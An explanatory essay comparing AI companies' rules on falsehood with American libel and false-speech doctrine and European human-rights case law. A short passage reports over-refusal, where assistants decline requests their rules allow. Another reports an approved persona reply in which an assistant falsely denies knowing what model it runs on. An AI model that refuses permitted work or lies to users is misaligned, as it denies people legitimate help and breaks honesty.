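# Lawful but false speech and what AI content policies borrow from free-speech doctrine

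## What lawful but false speech is, and what governs an assistant's answers

Lawful but false speech is a false statement that local law neither punishes nor gives anyone grounds to sue over. Many everyday falsehoods qualify, such as boasts, rumours and inflated crowd sizes. Courts, legislatures, publishers and, later, social media platforms used to be the main bodies deciding which false statements to allow. AI companies now make these decisions too, because they offer assistants, which are conversational models that answer questions and write text or make images on request. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish rules on falsehood, and parts of those rules resemble the doctrines that courts use to decide which speech a government may punish.

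Suppose a user asks an assistant for a short social media post with the sentence "Ten thousand people came to Saturday's harvest parade." The user explains that the real figure was about eight hundred and that the post should make the town look livelier than it is. Publishing that post would very probably be legal in the United States. It damages no one's reputation, and the user isn't trying to get money out of anyone. The closest precedent is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. According to *False Speech and the First Amendment* (2022), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, four Justices held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Two more Justices agreed that the law was invalid but applied a less demanding test. A false claim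 about a parade looks at least as safe as a false claim to a medal. But if the user sent the same figure to food vendors to sell them stall space at next year's parade, it would start to look like fraud.

The assistant may still refuse to write the post. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds anyone using its products, prohibits using them to "create or disseminate deceptive or misleading information" about events, even if no one suffers a loss.

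### Kinds of false speech

The parade can supply an example of each kind of statement that people tend to group together as "false".

| Kind | What distinguishes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | The speaker believes the false statement | The organiser misreads 800 as 8,000 and announces it |
| Lie | The speaker knows the statement is false and wants others to believe it | The organiser has the correct count and announces 10,000 |
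| Misinformation | The information is false, whatever the person spreading it believes | Residents repost the figure of 10,000, some in good faith and some not |
| Disinformation | The information is false and someone spreads it in order to deceive | The organiser runs twenty fake accounts that all post the figure |
| Opinion | No evidence could prove the statement true or false | "That was the loveliest parade in years" |
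| Satire | The statement is literally false and exaggerates to mock or comment | A humour site reports that astronauts complained about the noise |
| Fiction | The statement belongs to an invented story | A novel has 10,000 people marching through a town that does not exist |

These kinds overlap because "error" and "lie" describe a speaker's state of mind, while "misinformation" and "disinformation" describe information in circulation. The organiser's lie is disinformation when the fake accounts post it. When a cousin shares it in good faith, it is misinformation, though the cousin is not lying.

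Usage also varies. The Future of Free Speech's *Misinformation and the First Amendment* (2026), an explainer from an advocacy group, reserves "misinformation" for falsehoods spread without intent to deceive or harm. It defines "malinformation" as true information used misleadingly or out of context to inflict harm. A genuine photograph of the empty parade route, taken an hour before the start and posted to humiliate the organiser, would count. Because malinformation is true, a company rule against "misleading" information can cover more than false speech.

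Opinion, satire and fiction differ from the rest because nobody offers them as statements of fact. "The loveliest parade in years" is an opinion, but "the best-attended parade in years" is a factual claim that the town's records could refute. The status of such speech also depends partly on the audience and the setting. The astronaut story is satire on a humour site, but a reader who sees a screenshot of it without the site's name may take it for news. Readers are quite likely to make this mistake with a dull invented statistic, and less likely to make it with a story about astronauts.

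### Governments and private companies

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law". Freedom Forum (2026), an American organisation that teaches the public about the amendment, explains that it therefore applies only to government action, not to private companies, private universities or individuals. The restriction now covers state and local government as well as Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a 2019 opinion, quoted in Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’*, that the free-speech clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) says that restrictions imposed by private entities "usually" do not implicate the amendment, which leaves room for cases in which a court treats a private body as acting for the state.

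The user who wants the parade post therefore has no constitutional complaint against a company whose assistant declines to write it. If Congress banned assistants from writing false crowd figures, the company and perhaps the user could challenge that law in court, even though the user would see the same refusal.

So where a company's rules resemble free-speech doctrine, the company has borrowed the idea without any constitutional obligation to do so. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on impersonation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbid "defamation", a term from the law of reputation. Either company could delete its provision at any time, and OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen policy updates since February 2021. In the earliest entry, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets and Instagram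 posts, which assistants now routinely write.

Ordinary legislation can still require a company to have rules about falsehood. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the rules of thirty developers of large general-purpose AI models and the laws that affect them. Chinese regulatory guidance from February 2024 listed 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including the "dissemination of false and harmful information". The EU's AI Act, as it stood then, required developers to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to firms building on their models, but did not require them to restrict any particular use. A developer serving several countries may therefore have a rule on falsehood because a regulator requires it, because the company chose it, or both, and readers can't always tell which from the rule's text.

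### The layers that decide an answer

A user who asks for the parade post gets a single reply. Several separate mechanisms shape that reply, and they act on different things.

The usage policy is a contract with the user. Developers put their restrictions into terms of service or model licences, which makes them legally binding on whoever uses the model. Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions across the thirty policies. Explicit bans on misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 policies, tied with bans on harassment and abuse as the most common, while only nine policies restricted political content. A contract clause cannot by itself make a model refuse a request, but it sets out what users have agreed not to do and gives the company grounds to act against those who do it anyway.

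Behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's "constitution", concern the model. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring how closely models follow their makers' specifications, describes both. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Model Spec covers how the model should behave, while the usage policies cover how people should use the products.

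These two kinds of text can lead to different results for the same request. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec makes honesty a default that a developer (a customer building a product on the model) or a user can override only with an explicit instruction. A comment in the text adds that the model should comply with developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", but warns that using the output to mislead others may violate the usage policies. So OpenAI accepts that the model should produce some falsehoods that the customer may have no right to use. It is not obvious how this applies to the parade post. The honesty default also covers statements that mislead third parties, such as the post's readers, but the user's request is the kind of explicit instruction that can override a default. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, and the changes listed in its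 *Model Release Notes* include a clarification of how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

A behaviour document takes effect mostly through training, which shapes the model's dispositions. Developers filter some material out of the text a model learns from. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate candidate answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The result does not match the document exactly. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and it says the two may also differ because training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach something inconsistent with the text, and cannot cover every situation that real users bring. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a rule required it. Over-refusal, which means declining a request that the assistant's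 own rules, properly read, allow, is common enough that developers test for it. Klyman notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3 by measuring how often it wrongly treated harmless prompts as violations of the company's policy.

Automated filters act on individual inputs or outputs during a conversation. A common type is the safety classifier, a separate program that sorts text into permitted and prohibited categories and can block an answer the main model would otherwise give. Anthropic says that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy, so a comic writer whose piece triggers a filter may not have broken any rule.

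Account enforcement affects a person's access to the service. Anthropic says that it may warn users it suspects of violations, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI may also withdraw access or impose other penalties, and it lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake. Developers can base these measures on a pattern of use that no single request would reveal, such as requests for the same false crowd figure in twenty different voices. Outsiders can't easily tell how often people lose accounts over lawful falsehoods, since Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

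### Three points at which a falsehood can be judged

An assistant can assert the sentence "Ten thousand people came to Saturday's parade" or draft it for a user, and the user can publish it. Who might be deceived depends on how the sentence is used.

An assistant makes an assertion when, for example, a user who was away for the weekend asks how many people came and it answers "ten thousand". This user wants the truth and may have no other source, so it matters whether the answer is accurate, whether the assistant had any basis for it, and whether it conveyed its doubts. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest and a confident wrong answer lowest, below giving no answer. It also rules out white lies. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the assistant may not simply assure him that she will. A lawsuit over that reassurance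 is hard to imagine, so on this point OpenAI holds its model to a stricter standard than the law applies to a friend who says the same thing.

But the standard has exceptions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to pose as "Fred" and to deflect or lie if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4. The user suspects that such an instruction exists and tells the assistant to ignore it, but the approved reply is still that Fred isn't sure. That is a false statement in the assistant's own voice, which a rule on honesty would seem meant to prevent.

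Drafting is different because the only reader so far is the person who asked for the text. The user who requested the parade post already knows that eight hundred people came. In OpenAI's example, a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article about the economy. The approved answer includes an invented unemployment rate of 2.3%. According to the accompanying comment, this is not lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The same reasoning applies to a novelist's dialogue. Similarly, when a user asks for a persuasive argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the assistant should supply one, and doing so does not commit it to the conclusion.

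The purpose of the text remains open at the drafting stage, and the assistant usually has little information about it. OpenAI concedes that it "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". The user with the parade post was unusually candid. Most people would ask for the sentence without mentioning the real count, and an assistant with no information about the parade could not tell that the sentence was false. A teacher preparing an exercise on spotting false claims might send the same request.

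Publication brings in readers who do not know the real figure. Most legal questions about false speech arise at this stage because they depend on what the speaker knew, who relied on the statement and what harm followed. A court can examine those facts afterwards, but an assistant has to answer before any of them exist. This is one reason a company might write a broader rule than a legislature could, and a reason to expect that rule to cover harmless requests too. Anthropic's wording, "create or disseminate", covers both drafting and posting. OpenAI's comment on developers' requests emphasizes the later use.

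A text can also become deceptive after it is published. Someone may copy the invented unemployment rate from the satirical article and post it as a real statistic, although neither the assistant nor the person who commissioned the satire deceived anybody. If the user misuses the text, the company can suspend the account, but it cannot remove a post from another company's platform.

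## How American law decides which false statements can be punished

An American court ruling on a false statement considers more than whether it is false. It asks whether the statement is one of fact, whether it is false in a respect that matters, which side has to prove that, what the speaker knew, and what harm followed. Where a legislature has made the lie itself an offence, the court also asks whether something milder than punishment would have been enough. The statement stays lawful if the case against it fails on any of these questions.

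Most of these rules come from defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Written defamation is called libel. Suppose a local newspaper reports that the harvest parade's organiser pocketed $10,000 of the vendors' deposits, and she sues.

### Fact and material falsity

The organiser could not sue the newspaper for calling her "a disgrace", because no evidence could refute that. An accusation of theft is a factual claim, and since *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), adding "in our opinion" does not protect the newspaper.

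In defamation cases, courts disregard inaccuracies that leave the substance of a charge intact. The Supreme Court decided how far this rule goes in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than forty hours of interviews with him. Her profile quoted him as saying things that were not on the tapes, including a line in which he compared himself to an "intellectual gigolo". Masson argued that any change beyond correcting grammar made a quotation false. The court of appeals had excused altered quotations as long as they were rational interpretations of what he had said.

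Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, rejected both positions. Journalists who work from notes can't reproduce speech exactly, but readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own. A deliberate alteration therefore counts as a falsehood if it materially changes the meaning, so that the published version affects readers differently than the truth would. By the same test, a newspaper report of a crowd of 10,000 would not be materially false if the true number were 9,400, but it would be if the number were 800. Five of the six disputed passages could go to a jury under this test, and in 1994 a jury found for Malcolm.

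Some criminal statutes against false statements also do not cover statements that are true but misleading. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a Chicago politician had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans but mentioned only the first, for $110,000, when he disputed what he owed. Prosecutors charged him under a law against false statements meant to influence financial bodies. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this law does not cover misleading but true statements, and sent the case back for a decision on whether his statement was false.

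### The burden of proof

Under the common law that American states inherited from England, a newspaper sued for libel had to prove its story true. Pennsylvania still had that rule in the 1970s, when the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran five articles linking Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised beer and snack shops, to organised crime. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court held five to four that when a newspaper publishes on a matter of public concern, the Constitution requires the plaintiff to prove the story false, even if the plaintiff is a private citizen.

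Justice Sandra Day O'Connor based her reasoning on cases in which the evidence cannot show whether an accusation is true or false. Putting the burden of proof on the plaintiff lets some real libels go unpunished, but putting it on the newspaper would make some papers pay damages for accurate reporting, which the Court thought was worse. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a malicious writer could now choose accusations that the victim cannot disprove because the records are lost or the witnesses gone. This is a real drawback of the rule, as the majority admitted. The organiser would lose, for example, if the vendors' ledger burned in a fire and neither side could show where the deposits went.

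The Court did not decide what happens when the defendant is not a media organisation, so it is less clear how the law treats a neighbour who posts the same accusation online.

### What the speaker knew

In March 1960 the *New York Times* printed a full-page advertisement in which civil rights activists appealed for money, partly for the legal defence of Martin Luther King. The text, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), described "an unprecedented wave of terror" against Black students in the South and gave examples, several of which were wrong. Police had arrested King four times, not seven. They had gathered in large numbers near a Montgomery campus but had not surrounded it, and nobody had padlocked the students' dining hall.

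L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him. Alabama law presumed that he had suffered damage. The newspaper's only real defence was to prove the statements true in every detail, which it could not do. The jury awarded him the full $500,000 he had asked for.

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice William Brennan wrote that a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proving that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court called this "actual malice", although it does not require spite. The official must prove it with "convincing clarity", a heavier burden than the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Sullivan did not meet that burden. The *Times* had failed to check the advertisement against its own news files,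 but the Court regarded that as negligence at most. The Court also found too little evidence that the advertisement was about Sullivan.

Brennan's main concern was for people who tell the truth. If the law excuses only what a speaker can prove, critics of officials will hold back even accurate criticism, because they doubt they could prove it in court or fear the expense of trying. Lawyers call this the chilling effect. For example, an editor might have ten stories about officials, nine of them true, and be unable to tell which one is false. If printing the false one would cost the paper $500,000 and each story earns $5,000, the editor does best to print none of them, and readers lose the nine true stories.

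There was some evidence for the fear in Alabama. Justice Hugo Black noted in a separate opinion that officials there had eleven libel suits pending against the *Times* for a total of $5.6 million. But the Court did not try to measure how much true speech a stricter rule suppresses, and it is hard to see how anyone could count articles that were never written.

*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) settled what "reckless" means. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, went on television and read out a union member's sworn answers, which falsely implied that Herman Thompson, a deputy sheriff, had taken money from a union leader. St. Amant had no first-hand knowledge of the accusation and had not checked it with anyone. The Louisiana Supreme Court found this reckless. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Thompson had to show that St. Amant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about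 the accusation, not just that a prudent person would have acted differently.

Justice Byron White conceded that such a test might seem to reward ignorance, but he thought the risk worth taking. He added that a defendant cannot win merely by swearing to have believed the story. A jury may infer serious doubt if the defendant made the story up, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or repeated something so improbable that only a reckless person would pass it on.

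Courts still apply the standard this way. Alan Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor, sued CNN over its account of what he told the Senate at President Trump's first impeachment trial. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against him in 2025. According to the ABA Journal, the judges found that the evidence pointed to the reporters' "sincere—if mistaken or even overwrought—belief" in what they had said.

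Private people can win defamation suits more easily. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) arose after a Chicago policeman killed a young man and the family hired the lawyer Elmer Gertz to sue the policeman. A magazine published by the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, accused Gertz of helping to frame the policeman for murder, called him a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. Gertz had no criminal record and had played no part in the prosecution.

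The Court, again dividing five to four, ruled that Gertz did not have to prove actual malice, although it had applied a similar requirement to public figures in 1967. Justice Lewis Powell explained that private people, unlike most public officials and public figures, have not chosen a public role and usually cannot find an audience for a reply. A state may therefore let them recover damages by proving a lesser degree of fault, which in most states is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. But it may not hold a publisher liable for a defamatory falsehood if the publisher was not at fault.

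Powell wrote that there is "no constitutional value in false statements of fact", but also that the First Amendment "requires that we protect some falsehood in order to protect speech that matters". These statements are consistent because even careful speakers make mistakes, and a law that punished every mistake would discourage them from making true statements too. By the same reasoning, libel law does not protect deliberate lies, because deterring them does not suppress true statements.

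### What harm followed

*Gertz* also limited damages. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, including lost standing in the community and mental anguish. To recover punitive damages, or damages that a jury presumes without proof of injury, the plaintiff must prove actual malice. The Court later relaxed this requirement for purely private matters in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), where a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt.

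| Who sues | Fault needed for proven losses | Fault needed for presumed or punitive damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public official or public figure | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| Private person, matter of public concern | At least negligence | Actual malice |
| Private person, purely private matter | Whatever state law requires, usually negligence | Less than actual malice can be enough |

If the parade's organiser is a private person and the reporter misread a ledger, she can win by showing that a careful reporter would have read it correctly and that she lost a job because of the story. If she is the mayor, she can win only if the reporter seriously doubted that the story was true.

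None of the earlier questions rules out punishing the organiser for her inflated crowd figure, because it is a factual claim, far from the truth, and she knows it. But it injures nobody who could sue. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court considered whether a legislature may make such a lie a crime.

### The Stolen Valor case

In 2011, the government asked the Supreme Court to review a decision striking down the Stolen Valor Act of 2005 (Verrilli, Breuer and colleagues, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2011). The Act applied to anyone who "falsely represents himself or herself" as the holder of a military decoration. The maximum penalty for falsely claiming the highest honours was a year in prison (SCOTUSblog, *Opinion analysis*).

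Xavier Alvarez joined the board of a water district in Claremont, California. At his first public meeting, he falsely introduced himself as a retired marine and a Medal of Honor recipient. There was no evidence that he got a job or any money by lying.

The statute was very broad. The ABA Journal pointed out that its text required no intent, so a veteran who confused one medal with another would break the law, as would someone lying to impress a date. Justice Stephen Breyer and the dissenters read the Act more narrowly, as covering only knowing lies, but on that reading it still applied to the person lying to impress a date.

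Kennedy wrote for four Justices. The government may punish a few historic categories of speech for their content, including incitement, defamation and fraud, and he refused to add false statements to the list. The government quoted earlier remarks by the Court, such as Powell's, about the worthlessness of false facts. Kennedy replied that these remarks came from cases involving defamation, fraud or some other legally recognised injury, and that the Court had never treated falsity alone as sufficient grounds for punishment. He also worried that if Congress could punish this lie wherever anyone told it, even in a whisper at home, it could make a list of subjects on which lying was an offence.

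The Act therefore had to meet what Kennedy called exacting scrutiny. The government had to show a compelling interest and prove that the restriction was actually necessary to serve it. Kennedy accepted that protecting the honour of military medals was a compelling interest. But the government had no evidence that false claims had lowered the public's regard for the medals, and it could not show why counterspeech (answering false speech with more speech) would fail. Counterspeech had already worked in Alvarez's case. People ridiculed him online before the FBI began investigating, and the press reported the lie. A public database of recipients would let anyone check future claims.

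This argument works well for medals, because the government awards them and can confirm who has one. It is weaker for a rumour that no official record contradicts, or for a lie whose audience never sees the correction. Powell had written in *Gertz* that defamation law is rooted in the experience that the truth rarely catches up with a lie.

Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, voted to strike the Act down on narrower grounds. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court rules Stolen Valor Act unconstitutional* describes his standard of review as "intermediate". Breyer himself spoke of proportionality, under which a court weighs the harm a law does to speech against the importance of the law's legitimate aim, how well the law achieves it, and whether a less restrictive law would do. He thought false statements about easily checked facts deserved less protection than true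 speech or claims about religion, history or politics.

But Breyer thought false statements could still be useful. People lie to spare someone embarrassment, protect their privacy, comfort the sick or stop a panic, and teachers use false propositions to make students think. A broad criminal law also lets prosecutors single out liars they dislike. He suggested that a narrower statute, limited to lies that cause specific harm or are likely to, could serve the same purpose.

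Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, argued that the First Amendment does not protect false factual statements that inflict real harm and serve no legitimate interest. He thought the harm was plain, since some impostors collected veterans' benefits and the many false claims devalued the medals for those who had earned them. He also denied that the Act could chill true speech, because people know whether they have won a medal. That seems to me the hardest point for the plurality to answer, since *Gertz* protects falsehood to avoid chilling true speech. Alito agreed with the other justices, though, that the state should not police falsehoods about philosophy, religion, history and similar subjects, because the power to punish lies about them would endanger true speech.

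No opinion had five votes, so lower courts must still decide which test applies to a new law against lying. Congress took up Breyer's suggestion in the Stolen Valor Act of 2013. Under that Act, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*, the offence requires intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. Kennedy had also criticised the old Act for ignoring whether the liar sought material gain. Tushnet (2012), in *U.S. v. Alvarez*, identified a weakness in using material gain as a general dividing line, since people publish a great deal of fully protected speech, such as newspapers, for material gain.

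### Lies that remain punishable

The government had argued in *Alvarez* that plenty of laws already punish lying, and nothing in the decision invalidated them.

| Falsehood | What it can corrupt | State of mind required | Must someone suffer a loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | A decision to part with money or property | Knowledge and intent to deceive | Yes in an ordinary civil suit; no under the federal wire fraud statute |
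| Perjury | A court case or other official proceeding | Wilful falsehood under oath | No, but the lie must be material |
| Impersonating a federal officer | Dealings with someone who appears to hold public authority | Knowing pretence | No, but the impostor must act in the role or use it to seek something of value |
| Deceptive advertising | A consumer's choice | None, under the Federal Trade Commission Act | No, but the claim must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them |

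In each of these cases, the false statement bears on a particular transaction or official process and matters to what someone there will decide. The law does not always require intent to deceive, since an advertiser can break it by honest mistake. It does not always require financial loss either. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor had won painting work from Pennsylvania's transport department by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, and the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions without requiring proof that he meant to cause the state a financial loss.

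*Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) is a good example because it involved charitable fundraising, which the First Amendment strongly protects. The fundraisers kept 85 percent of what donors gave for Vietnam veterans. The Court had earlier struck down laws that capped such fees, and not mentioning the fee was not fraud by itself. But Illinois could sue fundraisers for fraud if they told donors that most of the money would go to veterans. The false crowd figure can also be grounds for a fraud suit when it is used in a sales pitch to food vendors.

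### Lies about elections

Courts have mostly refused to let states punish false campaign statements, even though an election lie also affects a decision, and a more important one than which food stall to choose.

Minnesota made it a crime to publish campaign material about a ballot question knowing that it was false or with reckless disregard for whether it was. Groups that campaigned against extra school funding challenged the law, and the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck it down in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). Anyone could file a complaint, so an opponent could use even a meritless one to tie up a campaign in legal proceedings when its speech mattered most. The judges thought campaigners could answer each other's false claims themselves.

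Ohio had a similar law on false statements about candidates. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. The billboard's owner refused to display it after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action. Driehaus then complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, where a panel found probable cause by two votes to one. He withdrew the complaint after losing his seat, so the law had kept the accusation off the billboard without any ruling on whether it was false.

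In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held Ohio's law unconstitutional. Ohio had no way to screen out frivolous complaints early and could not guarantee a ruling before election day. The law also covered falsehoods that made no difference to voters, and it applied to companies that only carried someone else's message. Both states' laws were struck down even though they required the speaker to know the statement was false or be reckless about its truth, the standard *Sullivan* sets for libel. A libel plaintiff can point to a damaged reputation, but these statutes protected the accuracy of political debate in general and let the state decide what was accurate.

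States can probably punish lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places. Some voters had worn buttons reading "Please I.D. Me", although Minnesota did not require identification. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in a footnote that the Court did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The remark does not bind lower courts, because the decision did not depend on it, but there are good reasons for it. The date and method of voting have official answers that don't depend on anyone's politics. Counterspeech may also come too late, since a voter who is deceived may not learn the truth until after the election. Justice Louis Brandeis, whose 1927 opinion in *Whitney v. California* is the classic statement of the case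 for counterspeech, recommended more speech "if there be time".

*United States v. Mackey* looked like a test of whether lies about voting procedure could be punished. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey, who posted on Twitter as "Ricky Vaughn", shared images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors said that at least 4,900 phone numbers had texted the number shown. No federal statute directly addressed one person's lie about voting procedure, so they charged him under a Reconstruction-era law against conspiracies to injure people in the exercise of their rights. Courthouse News Service's *Lack of evidence dooms far-right influencer's election interference conviction* (2025) reports that a jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

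In July 2025, the Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Mackey* because the evidence did not show that Mackey had conspired with anyone. Other users had discussed such images in private message groups he belonged to, but prosecutors could not prove that he had seen those discussions. The Defender Services Office's *Second Circuit Vacates Conviction for Twitter Disinformation Scheme* notes that the judges ordered an acquittal. They did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the posts. The footnote in *Mansky* therefore remains the Supreme Court's clearest guidance on this kind of lie. Virginia and some other states have laws aimed at false information meant to keep people from voting. With newer state laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings, it is also difficult to separate deception from satire.

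### Attempts to overturn *Sullivan*

The actual-malice rule is still the law in late 2026, though two Justices want to reconsider it. After losing to CNN, Alan Dershowitz asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Sullivan* and related decisions, and the Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026. Thomas (2026) dissented in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. He finds no basis for the standard in the Constitution's text or history, at least as it applies to public figures, and thinks the founding generation gave such people, if anything, stronger claims to damages than others.

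In his 2021 dissent in *Berisha v. Lawson*, Gorsuch made a more practical objection. He argued that publishers are now legally safest if they don't check their facts, a stronger version of White's worry from 1968. He also cited figures showing that trials of defamation and similar claims against the media fell from about 27 a year in the 1980s to three in 2018. The decline fits his argument, but more settlements or fewer newspapers could also explain it. Plaintiffs can still do well if they have good evidence of what a publisher believed. In 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a suit by Dominion, a maker of voting machines. Dominion had obtained internal messages in which Fox staff doubted the election-fraud claims the network was airing.

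The Supreme Court takes a case only if four Justices vote to hear it (Bomboy 2026, *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press*), and only Thomas and Gorsuch indicated that they would have heard Dershowitz's case against CNN. Quinn, in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*, reports that no other Justice has shown interest in revisiting *Sullivan*. Lower courts still apply it. Three days after the refusal, a judge ruled for the *Washington Post* in a $3.8 billion suit by Trump Media & Technology Group, which had not produced evidence from which a jury could find actual malice (Bomboy 2026).

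President Trump has his own petition against CNN before the Court, over the network's use of the phrase "Big Lie" to describe his claims about the 2020 election. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Klugh, Halpern and Brito (2026) ask whether an inflammatory label can turn a factual accusation into protected opinion. They do not ask the Court to overrule *Sullivan*. CNN had waived its right to respond, but on September 30 the Court requested a response, due on October 30, according to the docket in *Donald J. Trump, Petitioner v. Cable News Network, Inc* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026).

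If the Supreme Court overruled *Sullivan*, states would have more freedom to set their own standards, and those standards would differ. New York would still require actual malice in many suits over speech on matters of public interest, because a state statute has required it since 2020.

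## How European law treats false statements

The First Amendment lists no exceptions, so American judges have had to work out which lies a government may punish. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states including the United Kingdom, does include exceptions. Its first paragraph guarantees freedom of expression, and its second says that this freedom "carries with it duties and responsibilities" and sets out when a state may restrict it. Neither paragraph mentions truth. Anyone who believes that a state has violated the treaty can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg if that state's own courts have provided no remedy.

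### The three-part test

The European Court of Human Rights applies three tests to a restriction on speech. The restriction must be prescribed by law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary in a democratic society. If it fails any of these tests, the state has violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Suppose a country fines a parade organiser for announcing a crowd of 10,000 when she had counted 800. The law must first prohibit what she did, precisely enough that she could have foreseen the fine. An undefined offence of "spreading false news" might fail this test. The government must then connect the fine to an aim listed in Article 10, such as public safety, the prevention of disorder or crime, or the protection of the reputation or rights of others. Accuracy for its own sake is not on the list, but the government could argue that the fine protects vendors who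 rely on attendance figures, and the Court seldom rejects the aim a state puts forward.

The fine would probably fail at the third step. For a restriction to be "necessary", it must meet a pressing social need, the national courts must have given relevant and sufficient reasons for it, and the penalty must be proportionate. It is hard to see a pressing need to punish a boast that harmed nobody. If the organiser had falsely announced that the police had found a bomb on the route, the state could point to the danger of a stampede. A moderate fine would very likely pass in that case, though five years in prison might not. The approach resembles the proportionality review that Justice Breyer used in *Alvarez*, but the size of the penalty matters more in Strasbourg than it usually does in American free-speech cases.

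Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that the United States has also ratified, contains nearly the same test. Restrictions must be "provided by law" and necessary for an aim on a shorter list. A committee of experts monitors the treaty, but it cannot enforce its views as a court can.

Europe has no single rule on falsehood. The Convention mostly limits what states may punish and seldom requires them to punish anything, so a lie can be a crime in one member state and lawful in another. The Court also leaves national authorities some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation. Drzewicki reports in *Case Jezior v. Poland* that the judges in that case asked only whether the legislature's methods and their consequences were compatible with the Convention, and did not see it as their job to rule on whether the legislature had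 chosen suitable measures.

### False statements in election campaigns

The day before Ukraine's presidential election of October 1999, Sergey Salov, a lawyer for one of the candidates, got hold of a forged edition of the parliament's newspaper. It reported that President Leonid Kuchma had died and a coup had followed. Salov passed copies on. A court convicted him of interfering with citizens' right to vote and gave him a five-year suspended sentence. He also lost his licence to practise law.

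In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the Strasbourg court accepted that Ukraine had a legitimate aim, to give voters true information, but still found a violation of Article 10. Salov had not written the story and had doubts about it, the Ukrainian courts had not shown that he meant to deceive anyone, and he had only eight copies. The judges wrote that Article 10 does not prohibit passing on information "even if it is strongly suspected that this information might not be truthful".

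Under *St. Amant*, Salov's doubts could have counted as recklessness. But the judgment in his own case depended on its facts, especially the eight copies and the long sentence. The court did not decide whether a state could punish the forger, or someone who sent the story to a million voters knowing it was false.

Since 1998, Polish courts have been able to rule on false campaign material in a special 24-hour procedure, which is quicker than prosecution, according to *Summary Judicial Proceedings as a Measure for Electoral Disinformation*. Zenon Brzeziński, a candidate in the 2006 local elections, put out a booklet criticising local politicians. A court found it untrue, barred him from distributing it and penalised him financially. The Strasbourg court held unanimously that this violated Article 10 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *Brzeziński v Poland*). The Polish judges had classed his statements as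 lies almost at once, which deprived him of the protection that political criticism normally gets. ECHRCaseLaw's *Conviction for comments in an election campaign brochure* records an award of €9,700 for non-financial harm, nearly thirteen years after the election.

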